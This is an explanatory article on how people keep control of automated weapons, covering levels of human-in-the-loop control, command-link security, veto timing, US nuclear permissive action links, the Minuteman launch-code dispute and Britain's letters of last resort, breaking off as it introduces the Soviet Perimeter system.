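# Human control of automated weapons and the security of their command links

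## Degrees of automation and what a command link must carry

Automated weapons carry out part of an attack without a person, such as finding a target, identifying it, choosing when to fire or steering to impact. Examples include the guns and missiles that defend warships, armed drones that fly themselves while a distant operator picks the targets, and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors detect something that matches a stored description. People control these weapons partly through their design and the settings entered before launch, and partly through a command link, which carries orders to the weapon and reports back from it. Most command links use radio, so an enemy within range can listen in, jam the signal or try to send false orders. How much control people have depends on which steps are automated, how far a person can still intervene, how the link is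 protected, and what the weapon does when the link fails.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) reports that in 2017 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting, 49 of which met this definition. Most of the 49 defended ships, bases or territory against incoming projectiles, under an operator who could switch them off, and most ran on simple rule-based software rather than artificial intelligence.

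### Five levels of control

Military writers usually describe the human's role in terms of a loop. Cherry and Johnson (2021), in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, give the standard version. With a human in the loop, the machine does its task and then waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without reporting back, like a robot vacuum cleaner in an empty house. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes a definition of the last case that depends instead on the absence of human input. A drone that streamed video home but accepted no orders would arguably be out of the loop under that definition but not under Cherry and Johnson's.

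American policy instead distinguishes between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapon systems. A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. An autonomous system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, even if a supervisor can still override it. China proposed a much narrower definition of autonomous weapons in 2018. One of the characteristics it listed was that nobody can terminate the device once it has started, so a weapon with a working abort link would not count as autonomous.

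*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) sets out a finer scale, with five levels adapted from research on how people supervise machinery. Noel Sharkey is a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on such weapons. Each of the five levels places different demands on the command link and the operator.

| Sharkey's level | Human's place | What the link must carry during the attack | What the operator needs | If the link falls silent |
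|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | In the loop | Live video or other sensor data one way; orders, including an order to abort, the other | Full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, a means to abort | No new attack starts |
| 2. A program lists targets and a human chooses | In the loop | The list and the sensor data behind it; the human's choice | Enough awareness to judge every candidate, time to reject them all, a means to abort | No new attack starts |
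| 3. A program selects a target and a human must approve | In the loop | The proposed target and the evidence for it; an approval | Knowledge of the target beyond the program's own account, time to check, a means to refuse | No new attack starts |
| 4. A program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto | On the loop | Warning of the coming attack; a veto that arrives in time | Continuous awareness, time to react within the window, a working abort control | The attack goes ahead, unless designers programmed the weapon to hold fire |
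| 5. A program selects a target and attacks alone | Out of the loop | Nothing | Awareness and judgement before launch; no means to intervene afterwards | Nothing changes |

An operator who doesn't respond because they are distracted, overloaded or cut off prevents an attack at level 3, where the weapon needs approval, but permits one at level 4, where it attacks unless vetoed.

Sharkey's ideal on this scale is for the operator to deliberate over each target. Choosing from a list could be acceptable if the operator weighs the candidates, though people are tempted to take the first item on a ranked list. He rejects the other three levels, drawing on the psychological distinction between slow, deliberate reasoning and fast, automatic reasoning. Deliberation takes attention and memory, and stress easily disrupts it. People then reason automatically, so they suppress doubt, assign motives to the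 people on the screen, favour whatever the computer suggests and fail to consider what evidence is missing. For example, an operator who sees a man firing a rifle might conclude that he is hostile without looking around and noticing a wolf among the man's goats. Sharkey also objects to a veto because it lets an attack proceed by default, whereas the laws of war presume in favour of protecting civilians.

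Sharkey judges approval more harshly than his evidence supports. He relies on an experiment with an interface for supervising missiles in flight, in which operators became less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. The experiment shows a danger in approving a machine's proposals, but it does not rule out that an interface could reduce the danger by giving operators more time and showing them contrary evidence. Sharkey allows for that possibility when the operator chooses from a list.

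A weapon can have different levels of automation for different functions. The ICRC uses the term "shared control" for an armed drone whose operator directs the targeting while the machine handles flight and navigation. Engineers let machines in outer space and the deep sea run under supervision because signals take too long for anyone to steer them directly, and a slow link to a weapon gives its designers the same reason to do so.

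### What protects a link

A secure command link needs five properties, and they fail separately.

Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the traffic. Encryption provides this by scrambling each message so that only holders of the key can recover it. Without encryption, anyone with a suitable receiver can watch the same video as the operator.

Authenticity means that a message came from a holder of the right key, and integrity means that nobody altered it on the way. Encryption alone does not guarantee these properties. With some ciphers, an enemy who changes one bit of the encrypted message changes the same bit of the decrypted one, even without being able to read it. Links therefore also need authentication, typically a check value that only a key holder can compute.

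A command link also needs protection against replay, in which an enemy records a genuine order and transmits it again later. The copy passes every test of origin and alteration because a key holder sent the original and nobody changed it. The usual remedy is to include a counter or time stamp in the authenticated message so that the receiver can reject a repeat.

Availability means that messages arrive in time to be useful. Jamming attacks availability by drowning the signal in noise. Encryption does not help, because a receiver that cannot pick the message out of the noise has nothing to decrypt. The jammer often has the advantage of being closer to the receiver. Radio power in open space falls with the square of distance, so if an operator's transmitter is 50 km from a drone and an equally powerful jammer is 5 km away, the jammer's signal arrives a hundred times stronger. Designers respond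 with more transmitter power, antennas that receive from only one direction, or transmitters that hop between frequencies. A secret key can make hopping more effective by preventing the jammer from knowing which frequency comes next, but this hides the signal rather than encrypting its contents.

Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. Authentication stops spoofing on the command link but not elsewhere on the weapon. A drone that accepts a false satellite-navigation signal can carry out an authentic order in the wrong place, and the ICRC warns that machine-learning systems, including those that recognise images, can be deceived through their sensor inputs. Authentication also does not protect against a stolen key or a mistaken order from a commander with a valid key.

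These protections also conflict with one another. A receiver that rejects every doubtful message will sometimes reject a real veto that noise has damaged. Designers could require weaker proof for an abort order than for an attack order, on the grounds that a false abort does less harm, but an enemy who learned to forge aborts would then have an easy defence.

### What changes as the link carries less

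Jamming ends an attack by a drone whose operator must deliberate over each target, but it has no effect on a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own, unless that weapon depends on outside navigation signals. Automation is therefore one tempting way to counter jamming.

An autonomous weapon still depends on communication before launch, when someone tells it what to attack, where and for how long. The ICRC points out that its user works from a general target profile and knows neither the specific target nor the exact time and place of the attack. If an enemy forges the activation order, or a planner enters a bad target description, no later message will correct it. A remote drone operator may still notice a false order on seeing the wrong street on the screen, but an error in an autonomous weapon's instructions affects every attack it makes until its fuel runs out.

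A target description can also become wrong between the time someone writes it and the time the weapon acts on it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that has carried soldiers and then gone back to carrying passengers. For this reason the ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, which are much less likely to have become civilian by the time of the strike. Even then, a loitering munition may recognise one type of radar signal without fail, but its user still will not know which radar it will hit or who is nearby. Authentication can prove that a target description is the one the commander sent, but not that the description is accurate.

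Supervision by veto is an intermediate degree of automation, in which the weapon can attack without the link but a human can use the link to stop it. The link needs to carry only a single instruction to stop, but that instruction must arrive within seconds. Jamming removes the human's veto and leaves the weapon able to attack. It therefore damages human control more here than at other degrees of automation, unless the weapon's lost-link behaviour, which is what it is programmed to do when contact fails, is to hold fire.

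### How much time a veto leaves

An example with invented numbers shows how short those seconds can be. A defensive system on a ship detects a missile 20 km away. The missile flies at 800 metres per second, and the system must engage it before it comes within 8 km. It covers the 12 km between in 15 seconds. The computer takes 6 seconds to classify the object, and the display and the link together add a delay of 2. In general:

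human time = (detection distance − last engagement distance) ÷ speed − machine time − link delay

Here the operator has 15 − 6 − 2 = 7 seconds to notice the warning, judge whether the object is a missile or a friendly aircraft, and press a button. If five missiles arrive together and the computer classifies them in parallel, one operator handling them in turn has an average of 1.4 seconds for each.

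Better equipment would give the operator little extra time. Even with no display or link delay, the operator would have only 9 seconds, or 1.8 per missile. If a missile flew at 1,500 metres per second, the whole window would be 8 seconds, and the machine and the link would use all of it, leaving the operator none. To restore 7 seconds for each of the five slower missiles, the ship would have to detect them at 42.4 km, where a missile skimming the sea is normally still below the horizon of a ship's radar.

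The ICRC has suggested designing weapons so that the operator always gets an alert and enough time before an attack begins. Designers can do this for a remote weapon that hunts trucks by making it wait. A missile defence cannot wait in the same way, because the enemy's attack determines how much time the operator has. A mistaken veto may let a missile destroy the ship, while failing to veto a mistaken attack may kill a friendly pilot. Crews have made the second error, as in the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reports research showing that fighters under time pressure tend not to evaluate all the relevant information. It concludes, as Sharkey would not, that autonomous weapons could, in theory, help people in these situations.

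### Control in real time and control in advance

One of two main views in the debate over control is that a person must be able to intervene while the attack is under way. Sharkey's conditions for meaningful control, a term whose meaning states still dispute, include awareness of the target area at the time of the attack, the ability to react to changes since planning, active mental participation, time to deliberate and a means of rapid suspension. All of these except time to deliberate require either a commander on the spot or a good link. In 2019 the ICRC similarly called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements", but added that they were no panacea. The argument for this view is that civilians may walk into the area or soldiers may surrender after the attack begins, and only someone who can see this and reach the weapon can call off the attack.

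On the other view, people can exercise control beforehand, through design, testing and limits set before launch. Cherry and Johnson, two American officers who taught law at the US Naval War College, argue that the laws of war bind commanders, not machines, and that commanders already have the tools to control autonomous weapons. Lawyers review a new weapon before the armed forces adopt it. Rules of engagement can restrict its targets, range, time on station and munitions. Staff estimate the likely harm to civilians from each available weapon, and the commander may approve an autonomous one only if reasonably convinced that the harm will not be excessive. Cherry and Johnson compare the result to a platoon of Marines, who carry out their commander's intent within set bounds and choose the details themselves. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) explores a related idea, the advance control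 directive, a kind of contract in which people would authorise a system's future actions because events may move too fast, or too slowly, for real-time decisions.

One weakness of the platoon comparison is that Marines can recognise a man trying to surrender and understand why it matters, while a target profile may contain nothing about surrender. Cherry and Johnson partly answer this by expecting commanders to use such weapons only in simple environments, or where they can take precautions against harm to civilians. But they also write that approval stands only while the attack remains proportionate, up to the moment it happens, and that commanders must respond to new information while the weapon is on its way. Without a link, a commander cannot pass that information to the weapon. Their position therefore holds where nothing important is likely to change between launch and impact, and it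 weakens as the weapon flies longer or over busier ground.

Live control has the opposite weakness, as the 1.4-second veto shows. If operators don't have time to use a veto button wisely, it formally meets the requirement but gives them little actual control.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a report for Sharkey's own organisation, conclude that no single degree of control suits every weapon. In their account, the human acts as a fail-safe against unlawful attacks, ensures that someone answers for them, and keeps decisions about people's lives with a moral agent. They propose that, by default, a human should deliberate over each target or choose from a list. Anything looser would need an internationally agreed exception, written as an if-then rule that sets the level of control according to what the weapon is to do, where, and with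 what capabilities.

Amoroso and Tamburrini allow some fairly generous exceptions. Human approval of a machine's selection may be enough for targets that planners have already identified and mapped, since humans made the real decision earlier, or for targets of opportunity in a well-ordered setting where a human confirms that no civilians are present. A human veto may be enough for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as the American Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat loitering, swarming and learned behaviour as reasons for stricter control, because these make a weapon harder to predict, and they never accept attacks with no human involvement after activation. They also reject a Dutch approach that would place control in the planning stage, because it does not address targets that appear later and leaves the weapon unrestrained once deployed.

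Their exception for missile defence shows how much the two views depend on each other. When a salvo leaves a second or two per missile, the veto can add little protection for civilians. Most of it comes from decisions made in advance to keep the system near what it defends and have it fire at incoming projectiles.

Diplomats have not settled the matter either. A group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) has been negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular arms. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from that December, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves room for both camps' positions. In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to keep both the draft's specific measures on human control and its requirements for realistic testing and predictable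 targeting, which it considers essential to meaningful control. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. Another UN transcript shows that Türkiye then stated for the record that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. In November states gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument and left its legal force undecided, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

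## Code locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon until they enter the correct code. The United States developed the device in the early 1960s to keep control of weapons it had stationed with its allies in Europe. A PAL only checks the code and plays no part in choosing a target or deciding to attack. Someone other than the weapon's custodian normally holds the code, so people far from the weapon can prevent its use by withholding the code. If they lose contact with the custodian, the weapon stays locked, which makes the PAL a fail-safe device.

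### The weapons on allied bases

By 1960 NATO relied on American nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army, and many were on allied bases, ready for allied aircraft and missiles to carry. American law required the United States to keep possession of these weapons. In November and December 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, inspected more than fifteen installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. In February 1961 Chet Holifield, who led the group, wrote to President Kennedy, calling the custody system "fictional" and warning of accidental detonation and unauthorised use (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961).

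The inspectors worried most about aircraft on quick-reaction alert, which waited on the runway loaded with nuclear bombs. An allied pilot sat in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was a sentry on the tarmac. According to one account, whose details are unclear, the inspectors asked an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission. He replied that he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

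Agnew proposed an electronic lock, with Americans holding the master control. At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), Holifield recalled that the members had feared espionage and sabotage in unstable allied countries, or the seizure of weapons in a "Colonel's Revolt". The weapons laboratories began work on the device soon after the inspectors returned.

Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). In an attached paper, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims, in order of technical difficulty:

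- stopping a single "psychotic" individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in battle
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force

Wiesner thought existing measures gave some protection against a disturbed individual. But to make a captured weapon useless, engineers would first have to find a way for it to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

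Wiesner offered Kennedy five programmes. The narrowest covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, and would have cost about $3 million and finished in June 1963. Kennedy chose the broadest, which covered all the weapons assigned to NATO, including those of American forces, and would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964. Longer-range missiles and most bombs would get an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. As a stopgap, some bombs would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Wiesner had no hardware to offer for the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon that might be deployed near the front.

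People still disagree about whom the locks were meant to stop. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has pieced together the public record on PALs, argues in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that they addressed the physical capture of weapons and had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. The hearing supports him on where the idea came from. Holifield even complained that Kennedy had gone too far by including weapons on American ships and in sole American custody. But Wiesner wanted to restrain American forces as well as allied ones, and Kennedy chose the programme that covered both. Misuse by American troops in Europe was therefore one of the dangers behind the order, though it was not what first alarmed Congress.

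### How a PAL works

A design that Los Alamos scientists described in 1961 shows the general principle of a code lock. A coded receiver sits deep inside the weapon and interrupts the circuits that arm it. A cable runs from the receiver to a connector that the crew can reach, and the crew enters the code there. The receiver completes the arming circuits only when the code is correct. Until then the crew can guard the weapon, move it and load it onto an aircraft, but cannot arm it.

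A code lock restrains the officer guarding a weapon only if that officer does not have the code. Wiesner pointed out that commanders at any level could hold it, including the American officer guarding the weapon. Giving that officer the code would make the weapon as ready for use as it was before the lock was fitted, but would remove most of the control the lock provided.

Someone without the code could try to guess it. Suppose each attempt takes ten seconds. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so trying them all would take about 28 hours, and a patient thief would succeed in 14 on average. A six-digit code would take up to 116 days. A lock that shuts down after ten wrong entries does far more than the extra digits, because it limits the thief's chance of success to

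attempts allowed ÷ possible codes = 10 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000

however long the thief has the weapon.

An attacker can also try to bypass the lock. Designers of the first PALs relied on the difficulty of reaching the device, and some gave it false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. From 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory made the weapon disable itself if anyone interfered with the lock, rather than trying to build an indestructible lock. Only the factory could then restore the weapon. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, concludes that bypassing the early types was possible, though difficult, and that bypassing the newest appears to be impossible. He has never held a security clearance, so the second conclusion rests on what insiders have published.

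Published descriptions of the main types differ in some details, but broadly agree on the following.

| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later more | Blocks a socket, a circuit or access to the arming controls; in later versions two people can each hold half the combination |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missile warheads; the crew plugs in a portable device to enter the code |
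| Category B | 4 digits | For bombs; an aircrew can operate it from the cockpit, and custodians can relock the weapon or change its code |
| Category C | 6 digits | Locks out the user after too many wrong entries, as some late Category B devices also did |
| Category D | 6 digits | Accepts several codes, for arming different groups of weapons, for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Similar to Category D, with a longer code and more electronic control |

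An intruder could exploit the self-disabling feature to put a weapon out of action just by entering wrong codes. This risk is acceptable for a unit about to be overrun, because a disabled bomb is better than a captured one that works. It would be a more serious weakness in a weapon that its owner expected to need every day.

### Locks and safety devices

A PAL guards against unauthorized use of a weapon, while separate safety devices guard against accidental detonation in a fire, lightning strike or plane crash. In modern American weapons, a barrier isolates the firing components from stray electricity, and power can enter only through switches called strong links. One strong link closes only on a distinctive signal that shows human intent to arm the weapon. Another closes only after sensors detect the expected flight, such as the acceleration and free fall of a missile warhead. Other components,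 called weak links, fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the heat can damage the barrier.

Engineers want each of the two strong links to fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the links fail independently, both will fail in fewer than one accident in a million, which is the official requirement.

The signal for human intent shows why safety and security need different devices. It is 24 bits long, so a random burst of electrical noise would match it about once in 16.8 million tries, and the receiver locks up after a single wrong bit. Bellovin points out that the pattern is unclassified. Keeping it secret would not make an accidental match less likely, and would help only against someone who might look it up and send it deliberately, which the PAL is meant to prevent.

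A PAL is also no substitute for a weapon's safety devices. Crews of B-1 bombers on alert unlocked the PALs in their weapons before take-off and relied on a separate coded switch to prevent release without orders. If one of these bombers had crashed with its PALs unlocked, only the safety devices could have prevented a detonation.

### Who holds the codes

Using a weapon with a PAL requires both an authorisation and an unlock code. The president carries a card with codes that identify him to the officers who receive his order. Those officers then send a coded message down the chain of command, and each recipient checks that it is genuine. The PAL code is a separate number that unlocks the weapon. According to Bellovin, air bases hold PAL codes in encrypted form, and the authorisation message may contain the key to decrypt them.

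The weapon therefore does not authenticate the president's order. A PAL can check whether someone has the code, but not who they are or whether the president has given an order. It will unlock for a thief who enters a stolen code or an officer who enters the code without permission. A leaked code stays valid until someone changes it, which creates the same danger as the replayed orders described earlier.

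The armed forces change the codes periodically, and custodians have to update the weapons and the headquarters together, or a genuine order will arrive with a code that does not work. Category D devices make the task easier because one transmitted code can unlock a whole group of weapons and leave the others locked. A training code lets crews practise and get a realistic response without unlocking anything. In 2001 a new US code management system, with software and hardware for recoding and locking weapons, became fully operational, and by 2004 it served every permissive action link (PAL).

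### What cryptography contributes

Bellovin studied whether PALs held lessons for ordinary computer security. He worked from congressional testimony, laboratory reports and documents he obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, but admitted that he still knew nothing definite about how the devices work. He guessed that older types used rotors, like those in Second World War cipher machines, that completed an electrical path only when they were in the right positions. Newer types may use a microprocessor to decrypt the signals that close the strong links. He found no published evidence for a popular theory that the code decrypts the timing of the detonation.

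If this reconstruction is right, much of the security comes from physical engineering. The designers found a path that every attempt to arm the weapon must take, blocked it, and put a tamper-resistant skin around the block. The shortness of the codes supports Bellovin's view. A computer testing a million codes a second could try every six-digit code in one second and every 12-digit code in less than 12 days. Neither length would be safe if an enemy could copy encrypted data out of the weapon and test codes against it elsewhere. Such short codes are adequate only if the enemy has to make every guess on the weapon itself, which counts the failures.

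There is also a story that Kennedy's order led to public-key cryptography, in which one key can be public while its partner remains secret. This technique makes possible digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message without being able to forge one. A former chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency said at a Sandia cryptographer's retirement event that the order was the basis for the agency's invention of the technique in the 1960s. Bellovin found nothing in PALs that required public-key cryptography, and the only public-key PAL he could trace was a prototype from the late 1980s that never entered service. He tentatively suggests that the agency invented digital signatures to authenticate the arming code.

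Signatures would be better suited to the authorisation message than to the PAL code, because they could prove which authority sent the message, but they are long. According to Bellovin, extremely low frequency radio, which can reach submerged submarines, sends one bit per minute. At that rate, a 12-digit code would take about 40 minutes to send, and a compact modern signature of 512 bits would take eight and a half hours.

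### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying problem the always/never dilemma. Leaders want a nuclear weapon always to work when they properly order its use, and never to work otherwise. Most measures that serve one demand make the other harder to meet. A lock reduces the risk of unauthorised use but adds a way for an authorised attack to fail.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to leave the chairmanship of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to command NATO's forces in Europe, described the same conflict at the 1962 hearing. He accepted that locks served a purpose where foreign nationals might get hold of a weapon. But he said communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and he did not want American troops to be unable to use their weapons because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. Holifield shared this worry and said the inspectors had found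 that one base's link to NATO's commander in Paris depended on commercial and local telephone lines.

Wiesner argued that any system of control already requires a way to send the order to fire, and that the code can travel the same way. In an emergency, commanders could also release the codes to the custodians in the field. That would restore readiness only if the codes arrived before the enemy cut communications, and it would remove the lock's protection when frightened or desperate troops were most likely to misuse a weapon.

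Storing the codes in more places makes them more likely to survive an attack, but also more likely to leak. Suppose an attack has an even chance of destroying any one headquarters, and each headquarters has a 1% chance of leaking its codes. With a single headquarters, half of all attacks would leave the weapons locked for good. With five, assuming their fates are independent, that figure falls to about 3%, but the chance of a leak rises to about 5%. A planned attack would probably strike several headquarters at once, so the real benefit would be smaller.

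Many officers also resisted because they resented the suggestion that the country could not trust them, and the device's original name, "prohibited action link", probably added to the resentment. Senior generals also thought Kennedy too young, too inexperienced and too liberal, according to *When your security is too secure*, a 2025 post to a cryptography mailing list. In Bellovin's account, they accepted the locks because these let commanders place nuclear weapons close to the front in West Germany without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

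### Slow installation and the Minuteman code

The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority, but installation still took far longer than Wiesner had estimated. During the 1974 conflict between Greece and Turkey, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no PAL. The armed forces took another two years to finish installing the locks. In 1981, according to Bellovin, half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks; other accounts give that figure for American weapons in Europe.

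Officials considered the Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in silos in the United States, separately. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision until a feasibility report was ready. The missile's underground launch centres eventually got a coded panel. Bellovin classes this as a use control system rather than a PAL, because it controlled the missile's launch and would not have stopped a thief who removed the warhead.

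Bruce Blair, who was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 according to the National Park Service, later called this lock a sham. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set the code to eight zeros because it worried more about delays to a wartime launch than about an unauthorised one. Under the launch checklist, crews had to make sure that nobody had dialled in any other digit. When Blair told Robert McNamara, the former defence secretary, who believed he had personally ensured that the locks were installed, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

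When the House Armed Services Committee asked about the claim, the Air Force said that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. A manual from June 1973 gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the panel, and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. A manual from March 1978 includes such a step. According to the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, the command removed the enabling code from the launch centres between those dates and arranged to send it with the launch order.

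The official history is the strongest evidence, because it shows that crews had the code at hand before 1977, whatever its digits were. The claim that the switches stayed at zero during a launch depends on the missing checklist step and on the memory of Blair and, he says, thousands of other crew members. In its reported denial, the Air Force disputes only the digits and does not explain the 1977 change. Blair is probably right about the zeros, and almost certainly right that the panel did not prevent a crew from launching without higher authority.

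Blair's explanation for the change is less settled. In 2004 he implied that officials had acted on an article he co-wrote in 1977 about terrorists seizing a launch centre, and Bellovin also credits the article. The official history gives a different reason, which Blair adopted in 2015. The command wanted to let one member of each two-person crew sleep on duty, so it needed a technical barrier to replace that person's oversight.

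Even with the code set to zero, one rogue officer could not have fired the missiles, because both crew members had to turn their keys and a crew in another launch centre normally had to do the same. A secret code would have guarded against crews acting together or intruders who seized the centres. McNamara's surprise shows that a senior official can be wrong for years about whether a lock works if the people it restrains also set it.

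### Where such a lock is practicable

Britain never fitted PALs and relied on its officers instead. Crews armed its air-dropped bombs with a simple key until it retired the last of them in 1998. The Royal Navy objected to code locks because, it argued, its senior officers could be trusted to obey orders, and submarine crews can still launch without a code from shore. The Soviet Union turned down an American offer of PAL technology in 1971. It preferred to divide control among the military, the KGB and a political officer, though a former Soviet general later implied that technical controls existed as well. These arrangements avoid the risk that a code never arrives, but they offer little protection if an unauthorized person gets hold of a weapon.

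The American experience suggests that code locks are practical only if the owner has few enough weapons to fit, recode and repair the lock on each one. Even with the highest national priority, the United States needed more than a decade to equip its tactical weapons, and small weapons such as the Davy Crockett were hard to fit with locks. The experience also suggests that the owner must keep the weapons in constant custody, so that guards notice a theft before the thief has long to work on the lock, and so that technicians can change the codes.

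A code lock is practical only for a weapon that is rarely used, because each release of the code gives it to more people, and someone then has to replace it. A nuclear weapon can stay locked for its whole service life. Troops who fired a weapon every day would need the code so often that they would probably keep it beside the weapon, as the Minuteman crews did.

Finally, there must be time to send the code. The US Navy long did without PALs at sea, partly because messages to submarines are slow and unreliable, and partly because no foreign forces had custody of its weapons. A ship's crew with 15 seconds to stop an incoming missile could not wait for headquarters to unlock its guns. The guns would have to be unlocked beforehand, and the lock would then not prevent a mistaken shot.

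## Nuclear retaliation when the commander cannot be reached

A country that relies on nuclear deterrence threatens to answer a nuclear attack with one of its own. An enemy could try to prevent retaliation by killing the few people who may order it, or by cutting the links that carry their orders. Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026) notes that command systems, like the weapons themselves, would be prime targets in a nuclear war. Code locks make retaliation harder, because the unlock code has to get through as well as the order.

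One option is to make the weapons fail-deadly, meaning that they strike if they lose contact with the commander. But contact can fail for many reasons other than an attack, such as a broken aerial, and a missile that launched every time this happened would eventually start a war by accident. Governments have therefore required other conditions to be met before a strike, usually including a decision by people.

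The simplest arrangement is pre-delegation, in which leaders authorise subordinates in advance to use a weapon if they cannot reach their superiors. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised senior American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the president, and declassified records show that the arrangement lasted into the 1960s. Pre-delegation leaves the decision with a human, but it gives more people the power to start a nuclear war, and any of them might wrongly conclude that the president is dead.

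Retaliation does not have to be certain to deter. For an attacker who weighs costs and benefits, a first strike pays only if

gain from striking first > chance of retaliation × damage from retaliation

If the attacker expects retaliation to do fifty times as much damage as the strike is worth, a chance of retaliation just over 2% is enough to make the strike not worthwhile. The calculation changes for a leader who believes the other side is about to attack anyway, because holding back then looks dangerous too. A good arrangement therefore has to persuade the enemy that retaliation may well follow, without making either side more likely to act on a mistake.

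### The letters of last resort

Britain keeps its nuclear missiles on four Vanguard-class submarines, at least one of which is always at sea. The submarine on patrol listens for orders but avoids transmitting, which could reveal its position. The prime minister can order it to fire, and is thought to name deputies who can give the order if the prime minister is dead.

Each new British prime minister writes a letter to the commanding officers of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, for use if no one is left to give an order. According to Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*, the four letters are handwritten and identical, and each is kept in a safe inside another safe. The crew may open the letter only after concluding that Britain has been attacked and that no orders are coming. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are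 Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* describes the checks that come first, including listening for radio transmissions. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

Wikipedia's *Letters of last resort*, citing a BBC documentary, says the prime minister's letter can tell the submarine commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement, or to place the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States or Australia. *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* (Pashby, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence held no record of these options when a newsletter asked about them in 2026, as Andy Burnham was succeeding Keir Starmer. The list may still be right, because the letters are personal to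 the prime minister and the ministry may have no reason to record the options. But without an official record, the public has to rely on journalists and former officials.

The prime minister's letter is an order delivered before the link fails, so an enemy cannot jam it and could forge it only by getting into the safes. No machine takes part in the decision. The commander and several of the crew still have to carry out a launch, and they could refuse. If the letter leaves the choice to the commander, it amounts to pre-delegation. If it orders retaliation, the submarine is fail-deadly, though the response is slow and depends on people. If it forbids retaliation, the submarine is fail-safe. An enemy cannot know which instruction the letter contains, so even a prime minister who has secretly decided against retaliation keeps most of the deterrent effect.

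The letter's weakness is that it is written in advance, and the commander may not read it until years later. Its author has to choose a response without knowing who will attack, how heavily, or whether by mistake. The submarine partly makes up for this because it is hidden and in no imminent danger of destruction, so its crew can spend hours or days finding out whether British transmissions have really stopped or their own receiver has broken.

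*The bomber will always get through* (Thin Pinstriped Line, 2024) argues that the letters of last resort matter far less than their near-mythical reputation suggests. This is probably right about their practical use, because they apply only if an attack kills the prime minister and every deputy or cuts them all off from the submarine. Most of the deterrent effect comes from the submarine's ability to survive.

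### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union had a harder problem because it kept most of its warheads on land-based missiles that the United States could find and target. Its commanders feared losing the leadership and the missiles within the same half hour. They built Perimeter, informally known as the Dead Hand, to get a launch order to whatever missiles survived.

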